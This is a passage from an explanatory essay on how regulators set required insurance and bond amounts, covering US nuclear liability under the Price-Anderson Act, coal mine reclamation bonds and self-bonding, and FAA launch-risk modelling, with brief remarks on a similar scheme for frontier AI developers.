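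The secondary layer has never paid out. The most expensive US accident for the insurers was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pool paid about $71 million of the $140 million then available in the primary layer.

The Three Mile Island accident showed how quickly people can be paid when money is already available. Insurance staff arrived the day after the accident began and opened a local office two days later. Within five days of the accident, they had advanced money to 2,400 people, according to *Position Statement #54*, the American Nuclear Society's case for the Act. The insurers eventually paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 people for evacuation costs and $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant. The litigation lasted until 2003, and about two-fifths of what the insurance pool had spent by 1997 went to expenses rather than compensation.

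### The limit of liability and what lies above it

A large reactor's limit of liability equals its required amount plus any surcharge, so the letter that raised the primary layer by $50 million in 2024 also raised the most that victims could collect from the industry by the same amount. Unlike a shipowner's limit, the nuclear limit has no exception for gross negligence.

In return for the cap, operators must give up most of their legal defences after a serious release, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Claims go to a single federal court. The coverage extends to suppliers and contractors, so victims do not have to work out which company was responsible.

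The cap matters more because people living near a reactor cannot insure their homes against a nuclear accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, all US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Act covers them.

If the damage exceeds the cap, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public fully. The president must send Congress compensation plans within 90 days of a court finding that the damage may exceed the cap. The Act does not specify a source for the money, so Congress could appropriate public money or put a new tax on reactor owners. A later Congress could also decide to pay little.

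The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. People living near planned reactors had argued that the $560 million limit was arbitrary and deprived them of their right to compensation. The justices accepted that any ceiling would be arbitrary in a sense, because no one could know much about the size of the loss, but they did not think this made the cap unconstitutional. They also gave weight to Congress's commitment to act if the money ran out.

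By then the government's share of the $560 million was shrinking, because the Act reduced the federal indemnity by a dollar for every dollar of private cover above $60 million. Each increase in the policy limit and each reactor added to the retrospective scheme therefore replaced public money. In 1982 the primary layer was $160 million and each reactor's retrospective premium was at most $5 million. When the eightieth reactor joined, the private total reached $560 million and the federal indemnity for large reactors ended. The limit has since risen with the private layers.

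### The formula for small reactors

The NRC sets fixed amounts of $1 million to $2.5 million for the smallest reactors and uses a formula for others below 100 megawatts of electricity. The formula is the only part of the scheme in which the required amount depends directly on the population near the reactor.

The NRC multiplies the reactor's maximum heat output, in kilowatts, by $185 and then by a population factor between 1 and 2. The final amount cannot be less than $4.5 million or more than $74 million.

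To find the population factor, the NRC draws a circle around the reactor with a radius in miles equal to the square root of the reactor's heat output in megawatts. It then divides the population of each town wholly or partly inside the circle by the square of the distance from the reactor to the town's centre, and adds up the results. The factor is 1 if the total is 1,000 or less, and rises in steps of 0.2, reaching 2 when the total passes 9,000.

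For example, a reactor that produces 250 megawatts of heat and about 77 megawatts of electricity has a base amount of 250,000 kilowatts × $185, or $46.25 million, and its circle has a radius of about 15.8 miles. Suppose the circle contains a village of 3,000 people 2 miles away, a town of 20,000 at 5 miles and a city of 90,000 at 10 miles.

| Place | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Village | 3,000 ÷ 2² | 750 |
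| Town | 20,000 ÷ 5² | 800 |
| City | 90,000 ÷ 10² | 900 |
| Total | | 2,450 |

A total of 2,450 gives a factor of 1.2, so the operator must prove that it can pay $55.5 million.

The formula is as easy to check as tonnage, because it needs only the licence, a census and a map, and it reflects the potential harm better, because it counts the people who might suffer it. But a city of 2 million whose nearest edge is 16 miles from this reactor adds nothing to the required amount. And with a factor of 1.6 the amount reaches the $74 million ceiling, so a larger population would not raise it further.

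The ceiling seems to be left over from 1967, when the NRC's predecessor amended the formula soon after the pool first raised its limit, from $60 million to $74 million. If the ceiling was copied from what insurers were selling then, it has stayed the same while the amount they sell to large reactors has grown almost sevenfold.

The federal government still indemnifies operators of small reactors. It pays claims above the required amount, up to a total of about $560 million. When the operator has $74 million of insurance, taxpayers could owe another $486 million.

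The compensation available to victims therefore rises sharply at 100 megawatts. Victims of an accident at a 99-megawatt reactor could collect $560 million, mostly from taxpayers, while victims of an accident at a slightly bigger one could collect up to $16.3 billion, all from the industry. The company NuScale submitted a design to the NRC that puts up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. The plant could generate 462 megawatts, but because each reactor is below the threshold, one policy of at most $74 million would cover all of them.

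Congress also made an exception for slightly larger units. Several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts at one site count as a single reactor for retrospective premiums if they total no more than 1,300 megawatts. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, the owner of six 120-megawatt reactors would owe up to $165.9 million after an accident, including the surcharge, compared with $995.6 million for the owner of six large reactors.

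The NRC has studied higher amounts for small reactors. In April 2026 it proposed a simpler licensing process for very small reactors in *NRC Proposes a New Licensing Framework to Accelerate Safe, High-Volume Deployment* (2026). The proposal would also amend the part of the NRC's rules that contains these amounts.

### The cost of Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors released radioactive material, and authorities evacuated the surrounding area. The Congressional Research Service, relying on media reports, puts the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The American Nuclear Society's estimate of more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars probably includes losses beyond what victims claimed.

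Japanese law set no limit on the operator's liability but required only ¥120 billion in financial security, about $1.5 billion at the time. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, could not pay the rest of the damages without government help.

The American total of $16.3 billion is about 18% of $90 billion and 8% of $200 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates a higher limit of $47.8 billion for an accident like Fukushima, because three reactors would each trigger a round of retrospective premiums. That is still about half of the lower estimate. In that case each owner would owe nearly $500 million per reactor, and the NRC can spread the payments over a longer period if more than one accident happens in a year.

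A US accident might cost much less than Fukushima. The American Nuclear Society reports estimates, which the NRC collected from operators' risk studies, that a severe accident would cost $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion outside the plant. The two layers would pay the lowest estimate in full, with a charge of about $58 million per reactor, but less than a third of the highest. The Society concludes that the United States should not expect damage on the scale of Fukushima, but it accepts that Congress might have to provide more money.

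### One seller's capacity or the hazard?

Critics of the Act say that it subsidises nuclear power by protecting operators from the full cost of an accident. A narrower problem is that the primary layer depends on how much money the members of one pool are prepared to risk. The required amount is the same whether a site is remote or near a large city, and whether it has one reactor or four. The pool is also the only seller, so the NRC cannot compare its offer with another insurer's.

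The pool's limit is arguably a fair measure of how much risk the market can bear. American Nuclear Insurers' members keep about two-thirds of the risk under each policy and pass the rest to reinsurers around the world and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the nuclear utilities. The pool also has little reason to understate its capacity, because when it offers more coverage, every large plant must buy more.

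The price suggests there may be room for more cover, though. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the insurance costs about 0.014 cents per kilowatt-hour. The pool also puts about 75% of the premium into a reserve and returns part of that after ten years if claims across the industry have been low.

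World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* reports that insurers have suggested providing a further $10 billion to $15 billion of compulsory catastrophe cover for 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would cost $8 million to $16 million a year for the same reactor. A suggestion reported by an industry body is weak evidence of what insurers would sell, but it shows how much the required amount depends on the meaning of "reasonable". The maximum cover available may be very different at $1.1 million a year and at $10 million a year, and the Act does not specify which price the NRC should use.

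The hazard affects the premium but not the required amount. Seth Breitmaier, who directs specialty risk engineering at the pool, says in an interview published by the insurance broker WTW (*Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear*, 2026) that the pool charges more or less depending on population density and its engineers' view of the site. A valuable neighbour such as a data centre can also affect the price. The engineers review fire protection, groundwater monitoring, waste handling and emergency plans, and the pool may refuse to insure a site with hazards the operator has not dealt with.

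A primary layer too small to pay for a disaster can still give the insurance pool a reason to inspect the plant. But the pool's loss stops at $500 million, whether the accident costs $1 billion or $50 billion. The pool therefore has more reason to prevent the leaks and minor releases that produce most claims than to limit the damage from a very large accident.

The usual reply to the criticism is that the second layer makes up for the first. NRC staff told the commissioners in 2021 that the two layers together assure the public of a significant amount of money. This is right about the size of the total. Retrospective premiums raise it to more than thirty times the primary layer, so it hardly matters to the victims of a $10 billion accident whether insurers sell $500 million or $670 million of primary coverage.

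The second layer makes up for the small size of the first. But its amount is the number of reactors multiplied by a sum that Congress chose, so it does not depend on the possible loss either. If 20 reactors closed, the total would fall by about $3.3 billion, and the people living near the remaining plants would have less cover against the same danger. The highest of the operators' own loss estimates is about three and a half times the total, and the Act does not require the NRC to close that gap.

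In the same 2021 report to Congress, summarised in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the NRC called the scheme's cost to the public negligible. That is true of the money spent so far, but the public also bears much of the risk of any loss above $16.3 billion, which would cost it money only after an accident.

Retrospective premiums also need an industry with enough members to charge. In 1957 there were no other large reactors to share the cost, so the government promised $500 million. Private money did not replace that promise until 1982. At today's maximum premium, six reactors would raise less than $1 billion. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so a version of the Act for them would have to charge each company a far larger premium or begin with public money, as Congress did.

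## Amounts set by the estimated cost of a job: mine reclamation bonds

The damage from a surface coal mine is much easier to price than the damage from a reactor accident. The miner strips away soil and rock to reach the coal, and afterwards someone has to fill the pit, spread the topsoil and replant the land. Contractors do this work regularly, and their prices are easy to find.

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to restore (or "reclaim") the land they mine. Before mining, a company must submit a reclamation plan and post a performance bond large enough for the regulator to finish the plan if the company does not. Before the Act, many companies had abandoned their mines. By September 2017 a federal programme had spent about $3.9 billion on land mined before the Act, and at least $10.2 billion of work remained, according to the Government Accountability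 Office's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

The regulator is usually a state agency. The Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), part of the Interior Department, supervises the states and issues permits itself in Tennessee, in Washington and on some tribal land.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* sets a minimum bond of $10,000 per permit but no rate or ceiling. The regulator calculates the amount for each mine, using the company's own estimate as only one input. If the work costs less than the bond, the regulator returns the difference.

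### How the regulator estimates the cost

OSMRE's *Handbook for Calculation of Reclamation Bond Amounts* (2020) explains the method the agency uses for its own permits. States may use other methods. The 2000 edition instructed agency staff not to force the method on states.

The estimator begins by finding the point in the mine plan at which reclamation would cost the most. The company could fail at any time, and a bond that covers reclamation at the most expensive point should be enough at any other. In a mine with several layers of coal, that point often comes when the company has dug out the lowest layer, piled most of the rock elsewhere and refilled little of the pit. The longest pit isn't always the most expensive to reclaim, because a shorter one may need more rock moved, so the estimator may have to price several stages and compare them.

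The estimator then lists the tasks that would remain at that point and prices each one as if the regulator had hired an outside contractor. The main tasks are demolishing buildings, moving earth and replanting, and earthmoving almost always costs the most.

The pricing assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The estimator assumes that the company's machines are gone, so a contractor must bring its own, and that the pits flooded while the regulator was collecting the bond. The estimator prices labour at the wage rates federal contractors must pay, and counts equipment left on the site as a disposal cost, never as scrap to sell, since nobody can predict what a failing company will leave behind.

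Prices may rise before anyone does the reclamation work. The estimator can either add an allowance for inflation over the whole permit term, usually five years, or leave it out and update the bond on a fixed schedule. In the handbook's example, a construction price index rose from 201.2 to 222.9 in the five years to July 2018, so the estimator would multiply the cost by about 1.108.

Finally, the estimator adds indirect costs, such as moving machines to the site, redesigning the work and paying the contractor's overheads and profit. Most are standard percentages of the inflation-adjusted cost of the tasks, and some percentages depend on the size of the site. Overheads, for example, are 15% for sites under 90 acres and 10% for sites over 700 acres.

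### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a 120-acre mine and will have disturbed all of it by the point when reclamation would cost the most. The quantities and prices in this example are invented.

| Task | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refill the pit | 2 million cubic yards at 1,000 an hour is 2,000 hours, at $1,600 an hour | $3,200,000 |
| Spread topsoil | 200,000 cubic yards at $2 | $400,000 |
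| Demolish buildings | Contractor's price | $250,000 |
| Replant | 120 acres at $1,500, and half of them again after failures | $270,000 |
| Pump out and treat flood water once | Contractor's price | $80,000 |
| Total | | $4,200,000 |

An allowance of 10% for inflation raises the total to $4,620,000. The handbook's typical percentages for a site of this size then add the following:

| Indirect cost | Percentage | Amount |
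|---|---|---|
| Moving machines to and from the site | 7% | $323,400 |
| Contingency for unexpected events | 4% | $184,800 |
| Engineering redesign | 7% | $323,400 |
| Project management | 5% | $231,000 |
| Contractor's overheads | 13% | $600,600 |
| Contractor's profit | 7% | $323,400 |
| Total | 43% | $1,986,600 |

The required amount is $6,606,600, or $6.61 million after rounding. That is 57% more than the bare cost of the tasks.

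A company that still had its own machines at the mine might do the same work for $4 million. If it left the work undone, it would owe its surety $6.61 million, so a solvent company would save about $2.6 million by doing the work. The bond would cost it $66,000 to $99,000 a year at the 1% to 1.5% annual rate that Boyd reported for surety bonds.

The bond amount changes as the mine changes. If the company later gets permission to dig a deeper layer of coal that adds 500,000 cubic yards to the pit, refilling takes another 500 hours and costs another $800,000. With inflation and indirect costs, the bond rises by about $1.26 million.

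The bond also shrinks as the work gets done. Once the company has refilled and regraded the land, the regulator can release up to 60% of the bond, or about $3.96 million here. The remaining $2.64 million would cover the other tasks in the table, which would cost about $1.57 million at the same rates. The regulator keeps some of the bond until the plants have survived for five years, or ten in dry areas.

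Adjustments to bond amounts can be large. GAO found that OSMRE had asked for another $5.7 million in bonding for a mine on Navajo land, partly because the earlier estimate had left out the cost of bringing in machines. In 2017 Wyoming's regulator cut the bond for one mine by almost $35 million after fuel prices fell and its operator arranged to share equipment with a neighbouring mine.

### A defined job and an undefined accident

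This method works well for reclamation because the job is certain to arise and the regulator has already approved a plan for how the land should look. The regulator doesn't need to estimate the probability of anything except a few minor setbacks. Engineers may disagree about details such as how fast a truck can climb a hill, but their cost estimates will seldom differ by a factor of ten. The method might also suit a developer's duty to guard or delete an AI model after going out of business, but it would not suit the harm the model could do.

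The method's record is reasonably good. Between July 2007 and June 2016, regulators collected more than 450 bonds because companies had not finished the reclamation work. The money covered the work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%, and regulators did not yet know the result in the rest. The bond was enough in about 70% of the cases with a known result. These figures exclude state pools. GAO also did not ask how large the shortfalls were, so a few expensive failures could matter more than the percentages suggest.

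For accidents, the same regulations require a mining company to carry liability insurance covering injuries and property damage, with a fixed minimum of $300,000 per occurrence and $500,000 in total. The insurance should also be adequate to compensate the people harmed, but the regulations include no method for calculating an adequate amount. The minimum does not depend on the mine's size or on how many people live nearby.

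In 1972 a coal-waste dam collapsed at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia and killed 125 people. The minimum for one occurrence would come to $2,400 per death, with nothing left for damaged houses. Inflation has also reduced the minimum's value. The last permanent amendment to the insurance section in the 2018 edition of the code dates from 1989, and by 2024 prices were about two and a half times as high.

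Damage from sinking ground above an underground mine falls between the two kinds of harm. The company's liability insurance may cover damage to houses and wells. If it doesn't, and the company fails to repair the damage in time, the regulator must demand an additional bond for the cost of the repairs, which by then is known.

### Estimates that left something out

Some bonds were too small because the regulator had miscalculated them. In 2010 OSMRE reviewed bonds in 23 states, and in 10 of them it could not tell whether the bond for at least one permit was large enough. Kentucky had left out costs such as moving machines to the site, and Pennsylvania had not used the actual size of the pits. Errors like these are fairly easy to correct. By early 2017 Pennsylvania had recalculated the bond for every mine and collected the extra money from all but two.

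An estimate is harder to correct when the company departs from its plan, because the estimate is based on the company following it. OSMRE found that a company in Tennessee had left a slope too steep, and asked for another $272,000 to regrade it. If a company has no money, the regulator may discover the extra work only when the regulator has to pay for it.

The most serious omission is the cost of treating polluted water. Mining can expose minerals that react with air and make water acidic, and that water may carry metals into streams for decades. Regulators are allowed to approve a mine only if they do not expect it to cause long-term water pollution, so the first estimate includes nothing for long-term treatment. The contingency allowance is too small to cover it, since it is only a small percentage of the cost of the planned work.

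When pollution does appear, the regulator must increase the bond to cover all future treatment. Suppose treating the water at the 120-acre mine costs $200,000 a year indefinitely. A fund that earns 3% a year above inflation would need about $6.7 million to pay for this, which doubles the required amount. If the fund earns only 2%, it would need $10 million.

The demand for a larger bond often comes late in a mine's life, when the company has little coal left to sell. OSMRE officials told GAO that pressing a financially weak company for more money could drive it out of business. In Utah, the regulator reviewed one mine in 2014 and asked for $195,000 on top of the existing $445,000 bond. The company had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, and it never paid. The state expected the original bond to cover reclamation, but it might not have if the water had needed treatment.

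Surety bonds also suit this kind of cost badly, because sureties prefer obligations with an end date. Pennsylvania and Tennessee therefore allow companies to put money into trust funds that produce income to pay for treatment. West Virginia runs a treatment fund financed mainly by a tax on coal. A trust fund can cover costs that have no end date, but it has to be fully funded before the company fails.

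### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

An accurate estimate is of little use if the bond cannot be collected. The 1977 Act lets states accept a self-bond, which is backed by the company's own balance sheet. GAO compared the federal rules for coal, hardrock mining, oil and gas, wind, and solar power and found that only the coal rules allowed self-bonds.

To qualify, a company must have operated for at least five years and pass one of these tests:

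- Its latest bonds have a credit rating of A or higher.
- It has a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, owes no more than 2.5 times its net worth, and has short-term assets of at least 1.2 times its short-term debts.
- It has at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States and meets the same two limits on debt.

A mine operator's self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. A parent company that passes the self-bonding tests can also guarantee the operator's bond.

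These tests rely on past accounts, and a coal company's assets can lose value quickly. Suppose a company has $4 billion of assets and $2.4 billion of debts, all in the United States, and enough short-term assets. Its net worth is $1.6 billion and its debts are 1.5 times that, so it can self-bond up to $400 million. If coal prices drop and its assets lose 40% of their value, its net worth falls to zero. It must then replace the self-bonds within 90 days, when a surety would be least willing to issue a bond.

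Three of the largest American coal companies held about $2 billion in self-bonds when they filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. In 2015 Wyoming ordered one company to replace a self-bond of $411 million, but it went bankrupt without doing so. The state let it keep mining without a valid bond, because it judged that the company was more likely to pay for reclamation if the mine stayed open. In return, the state got a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the bond, in case the company was liquidated.

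The gamble worked, because the company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the state's order. By October 2017 the Interior Department reported that all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. Taxpayers were lucky that the companies reorganised instead of closing. If Wyoming's company had closed, the state might have recovered little more than the $61 million.

State regulators also had trouble checking whether companies met the tests. The 25% limit applies to a company's combined self-bonds in all states, but a state usually looks only at the mines within its borders. A healthy subsidiary can also qualify while its parent is in financial trouble, even though the parent may later drain the subsidiary's assets.

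Surety bonds are much safer, but they can also fail. A surety that had guaranteed $760,000 for four mines in Alabama became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected only $127,000.

### State pools that fell short

The Act lets a state replace full bonds with a pool. A company posts a smaller bond, often a flat sum per acre, and pays into a shared fund, commonly through a fee on each ton of coal it mines. If a company fails, the state uses that company's bond first and takes the rest of the money from the fund. OSMRE's rules require a pool to hold enough to finish reclamation at any site in default and to give companies a substantial reason to reclaim their sites themselves.

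In West Virginia the bond is at most $5,000 an acre, or $600,000 for the 120-acre mine in the example, which is about 9% of the estimate. A related brief from West Virginia University similarly says that bonds have historically paid only 10% of the cost of reclamation, and the university's *West Virginia's Mine Land Reclamation System* (2024) describes a system that depends heavily on the fund. A company that abandoned the example mine would lose $600,000 and avoid several million dollars of work, so it would have much less reason to finish than it would under a full bond.

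Revenue from the tax that supports the fund also shrinks as coal production falls, which is when more companies are likely to fail. In March 2020, ERP Environmental Fund, which held more than 100 permits, laid off its workers and stopped operating. *U.S. Interior Dept. orders W.Va. to bolster coal mine cleanup program* (Marshall, 2021) reported that the company's insolvency threatened the fund's survival. The state sued the company. According to *Coal mine Special Reclamation*, by the environmental group West Virginia Highlands Conservancy, the state told the court that one of its main sureties might fail and that it needed to avoid exhausting the fund. A single surety holds 66.9% of the state's surety bonds.

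West Virginia state auditors found in 2021 that the fund had no known backup plan if it became insolvent and that 70 companies were behind on $5.3 million of the tax, according to Associated Press' *West Virginia audit* (2021). An earlier audit, released in January 2012, had included a finding titled "Unable to Determine Adequacy of Bond Amounts", which the West Virginia Legislative Post Audit Division's *Follow-up Post Audit to Special Reclamation Funds & Fund 8796 Audit Report* later revisited. In August 2021 the Interior Department told West Virginia that its programme violated federal law.

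The state responded by creating a mutual insurance company for reclamation costs (Insurance Journal, *WV Governor Signs Bill Creating Mutual Company for Mine Reclamation Costs*, 2022). A new insurer may reduce the dependence on one surety, but it does not by itself bring the bonds closer to the cost of the work. According to PolicyRisk's *OSM Greenlights More West Virginia Mining Bond Updates*, a summary of a federal notice, OSMRE has also let the state set bonds as low as $1,000 an acre for piles of surplus rock, which previously required the full $5,000.

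Ohio has moved towards setting bonds by the estimated cost of reclamation. OSMRE approved parts of the state's revised bond pool in 2026, and the changes include an option for companies to post a bond for the full cost, according to PolicyRisk's *Mining Rules Rewind*.

### A formula for hardrock mines

The 1977 Act does not cover gold, copper and other hardrock mines. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land they use, stopped accepting self-bonds from them in 2001 after a series of bankruptcies. It reasoned that a company financially sound enough to self-bond should have little trouble getting another kind of guarantee.

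The Superfund law separately required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make some industries prove they could pay for cleanups. The EPA did not propose such a rule for hardrock mines until January 2017, after environmental groups went to court. The proposed rule used a formula instead of an engineer's estimate for each mine. A company would enter facts such as the area of its pits and waste heaps and the amount of water it had to treat. The formula would calculate a cleanup cost from these, then add sums for damage to natural resources and for health studies.

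This formula combined a size measure with a job estimate. A regulator could check the area of a waste heap almost as easily as a ship's tonnage, and the formula included pollution costs that a reclamation estimate may leave out. But a formula that uses typical costs will set the amount too high for some mines and too low for others, since two heaps of the same size may contain very different rock.

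Mining companies and western states objected that the rule would duplicate the bonds mines already had to post. In December 2017 the EPA decided not to adopt it, saying that modern mining practices and existing state and federal rules already dealt with the risk, so the requirement would be an unnecessary burden. Environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019).

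The EPA's argument depends on how well the existing bonds work. Modern mines are probably less likely to leave a large bill than mines that closed decades ago. However, GAO had reported in 2005 that the Bureau of Land Management needed to better manage its financial guarantees for hardrock mines to ensure they covered reclamation costs.

### Why regulators left the amounts alone

Regulators often hesitate to demand more money because doing so could cause the failure they fear. A company that has to find a surety in a bad year may stop mining and lose the income it needs to pay for reclamation. This is a good reason to be patient with a company already in trouble, as Wyoming was, but a weaker reason to accept a small bond or a self-bond from a healthy company that could afford a better one.

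When OSMRE approved the rules for self-bonds in 1983, it noted that some companies were so financially sound that they were unlikely to go bankrupt, and it wanted tests that a regulator could apply without hiring financial experts. Officials told GAO that large coal companies' finances are now so complex that regulators often need such experts.

In August 2016 OSMRE advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds until the coal market recovered. It withdrew the advice in 2017, after an executive order told agencies to review rules that might burden domestic energy production. The Interior Department also reconsidered whether it needed to change its bonding rules.

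Luke Popovich of the National Mining Association said that GAO's recommendation to end self-bonds appeared unfounded and might do harm by putting a greater burden on the surety industry, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'*. Self-bonds cost mining companies nothing, whereas $2 billion of surety bonds at 1% to 1.5% a year would have cost the three bankrupt companies $20 million to $30 million a year.

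The surety industry's capacity is a fair concern, particularly in a state where one surety holds two-thirds of the bonds. But the companies that went bankrupt largely replaced their self-bonds, which suggests the surety market had room for them. In 2017, self-bonds were only about $1.2 billion of the $10.2 billion in coal reclamation bonds nationwide, while sureties already guaranteed $7.8 billion. Virginia has stopped accepting self-bonds because of the risk to taxpayers.

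Only Congress can end them everywhere, because the Act lets states choose whether to allow them. A bill to do so did not get past a House committee in 2024, and GAO reported that Congress had still not acted by February 2026.

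## Amounts set by a modelled accident: commercial space launches

Mining regulators estimate the cost of work that will certainly be needed, whereas a rocket launch will almost certainly hurt nobody on the ground. *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), written by the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an industry committee advising the regulator, reports that no bystander suffered bodily injury in about 1,000 American launches between 1986 and early 2024. But a rocket that broke up over a town could kill many people, and there is no record of such accidents from which to estimate the cost.

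The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, first chooses how small the chance must be that claims exceed the required amount. It then simulates thousands of accidents to find the amount that meets this limit. Of the four methods, this one looks most suitable for rare disasters, including any that frontier AI might cause, because it starts by deciding how unlikely an accident the firm must be ready for.

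### The statute and its caps

The requirement dates from 1988. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, a company with a launch licence must buy liability insurance, or otherwise prove that it can pay, up to the maximum probable loss. It must do this separately for claims by third parties and for damage to government property, such as buildings at a federal launch site. The FAA has 90 days to determine the amounts after a company submits the necessary information.

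The insurance must also protect the company's customers and contractors, and the government. The government needs this protection because a treaty makes the United States liable to other countries for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if no one was careless. The companies taking part in a launch agree not to sue each other, so the insurance mostly covers claims from people not involved in the launch.

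The required amount cannot exceed $500 million for third-party claims or $100 million for government property. If the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable cost is less than these figures, that amount becomes the cap. Unlike the similar test for large reactors, this one only limits a calculated amount.

The $500 million cap has seldom limited the amount required. In 2016 the required amounts for third-party claims ranged from $10 million to $99 million and averaged about $51 million, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018). By 2024 they were often around $100 million. The industry committee thought that $300 million to $400 million of cover would be unreasonable and probably unobtainable if every launch company needed it. If it is right, the limit of the world insurance market would apply well before the requirement reached $500 million.

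The statute does not define "reasonable cost". The committee proposed using a standard from government purchasing rules, under which a cost is reasonable if a prudent person in a competitive business would pay it. A premium would then be unreasonable if it made the company uncompetitive in the global launch market. That would tie the cap partly to what foreign rivals pay, which is unrelated to the danger to people under the flight path.

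### From a list of failures to a dollar figure

FAA regulations define the maximum probable loss as the greatest loss that is "reasonably expected" to result from the launch. A loss to third parties meets that standard if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million, and a loss to government property or personnel meets it if its probability is at least 1 in 100,000. The FAA's reason for the difference is that the government, by supporting launches, accepts more risk than uninvolved members of the public do.

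The calculation for third parties goes roughly as follows:

1. The FAA lists the ways the vehicle could fail at each moment of the flight and estimates the probability of each.
2. Software simulates thousands of these accidents and predicts where the debris would land.
3. The FAA compares the debris with the locations of people and buildings, and counts the casualties in each accident. A casualty is a death or a serious injury.
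4. It works out the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. The resulting curve is called a risk profile.
5. It finds the largest number of casualties that still meets the threshold, multiplies it by $3 million and adds property damage.

Suppose the simulations for one launch produce only four accidents that hurt anybody. These numbers are invented.

| Where the debris lands | Casualties | Chance of this accident | Chance of one at least as bad |
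|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat | 2 | 20 in 10 million | 31.5 in 10 million |
| Beach | 10 | 8 in 10 million | 11.5 in 10 million |
| Warehouse | 20 | 3 in 10 million | 3.5 in 10 million |
| Town centre | 200 | 0.5 in 10 million | 0.5 in 10 million |

The town-centre accident has a probability below 1 in 10 million, so the FAA excludes it. The warehouse accident meets the threshold, and its 20 casualties cost $60 million. In 2018 GAO reported that the FAA normally added 25% for property damage, which brings the required amount to $75 million.

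At the same prices, the town-centre accident would cost $750 million, but it does not affect the required amount. It would not affect the amount even if it injured 2,000 people, which is a serious weakness of the method when losses are heavy-tailed.

The FAA normally sets one amount for the flight and another for pre-flight preparations, when a fueled rocket could explode on the pad. Casualties determine nearly all of the pre-flight amount and about 80% of the flight amount, according to an FAA estimate given to the committee.

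The present method replaced a much simpler one in 2015 and 2016. The FAA used to model a single breakup, estimate the area its debris would cover and multiply that by the population density to get the number of people hit. Near the launch site, it increased that number by half to allow for fires and collapsing buildings, valued each casualty at $3 million and added 50% for property. If debris would hit ten people, for example, the FAA counted 15 casualties and arrived at $67.5 million.

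Anyone could check that figure with a map and simple arithmetic. In a 2017 report to Congress, the FAA said the old method produced cautious amounts that did not necessarily match the real risks. It also said the method worked badly for small rockets in remote areas and for vehicles returning from orbit.

### What the modelling achieves, and how to check it

The main advantage of the modelled amount is that it depends on the danger of the particular launch. A small rocket flying over empty ocean can have a much lower requirement than a large one launched near a city, whereas every large nuclear site needs the same $500 million policy. A launch company can also lower its requirement by choosing a safer site or flight path. This would be easier if the company could run the calculation itself, which the committee asked for.

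The FAA can also calculate the maximum probable loss from work it already needs for licensing. Before it grants a licence, it must estimate the average number of casualties the launch would cause, using the same failure, debris and population data. It told Congress that the extra burden of calculating the maximum probable loss was therefore minimal. A regulator without an existing safety analysis would have to develop one first.

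The weak point is the probabilities, because no launch record will ever be long enough to show whether they are right. If the true chance of the town-centre accident in the example were 2 in 10 million instead of 0.5 in 10 million, the accident would meet the threshold, and the calculation would give $750 million, which the statutory cap would cut to $500 million. This fourfold difference in probability would make the required amount almost seven times as large.

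Launch companies also complain that they cannot check the calculation. The FAA relies on software that a contractor adapted, and the committee said that the FAA refused its request for full access to the contractor's reports without explaining why. The committee acknowledged that there may be good reasons for the refusal. It asked the FAA to publish its method, tell each company which factors most affect its amount, and pay for an independent review. Oil tanker owners do not need these measures because they can calculate their amount by multiplying the ship's tonnage by a set rate.

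Some of the disputes are about who should be counted in the model. Companies sometimes invite future customers, reporters or astronauts' families to watch from inside a hazardous area, and the FAA counts most of these guests as members of the public. The committee wanted a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for guests who have agreed to accept the risk, which would reduce the insurance the rocket's owner needs without reducing the danger to the guests.

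### Why one in ten million?

When the FAA proposed the rules in 1996, it explained why it chose a threshold of 1 in 10 million. It thought that a launch from a federal site had no more than about a 1 in 1 million chance of injuring a member of the public. With a threshold of 1 in 1 million, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and companies would have needed no third-party insurance, which the FAA did not believe Congress had intended.

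The FAA therefore based the threshold on the wish for a meaningful amount of insurance, not on any study of what victims or taxpayers should bear. The industry committee made this its main argument for moving the threshold to 1 in 1 million.

In the example, the warehouse accident would no longer count, because the chance of an accident at least that bad is only 3.5 in 10 million. The beach accident, with 10 casualties, would set the amount instead, and the requirement would fall by half, to $37.5 million. The cut would vary between launches, depending on how quickly the chance of an accident falls as its size increases.

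If the model is right, this would cost taxpayers about $13 a launch on average, because the government would take over the $37.5 million between the old amount and the new one, and claims would reach that layer in 3.5 launches out of 10 million. An insurer would surely charge more, since it has to allow for mistakes in the model and keep capital ready. The lower threshold would also make the amount less sensitive to errors about the rarest accidents. For example, the fourfold error about the town centre would not change the amount set at 1 in 1 million.

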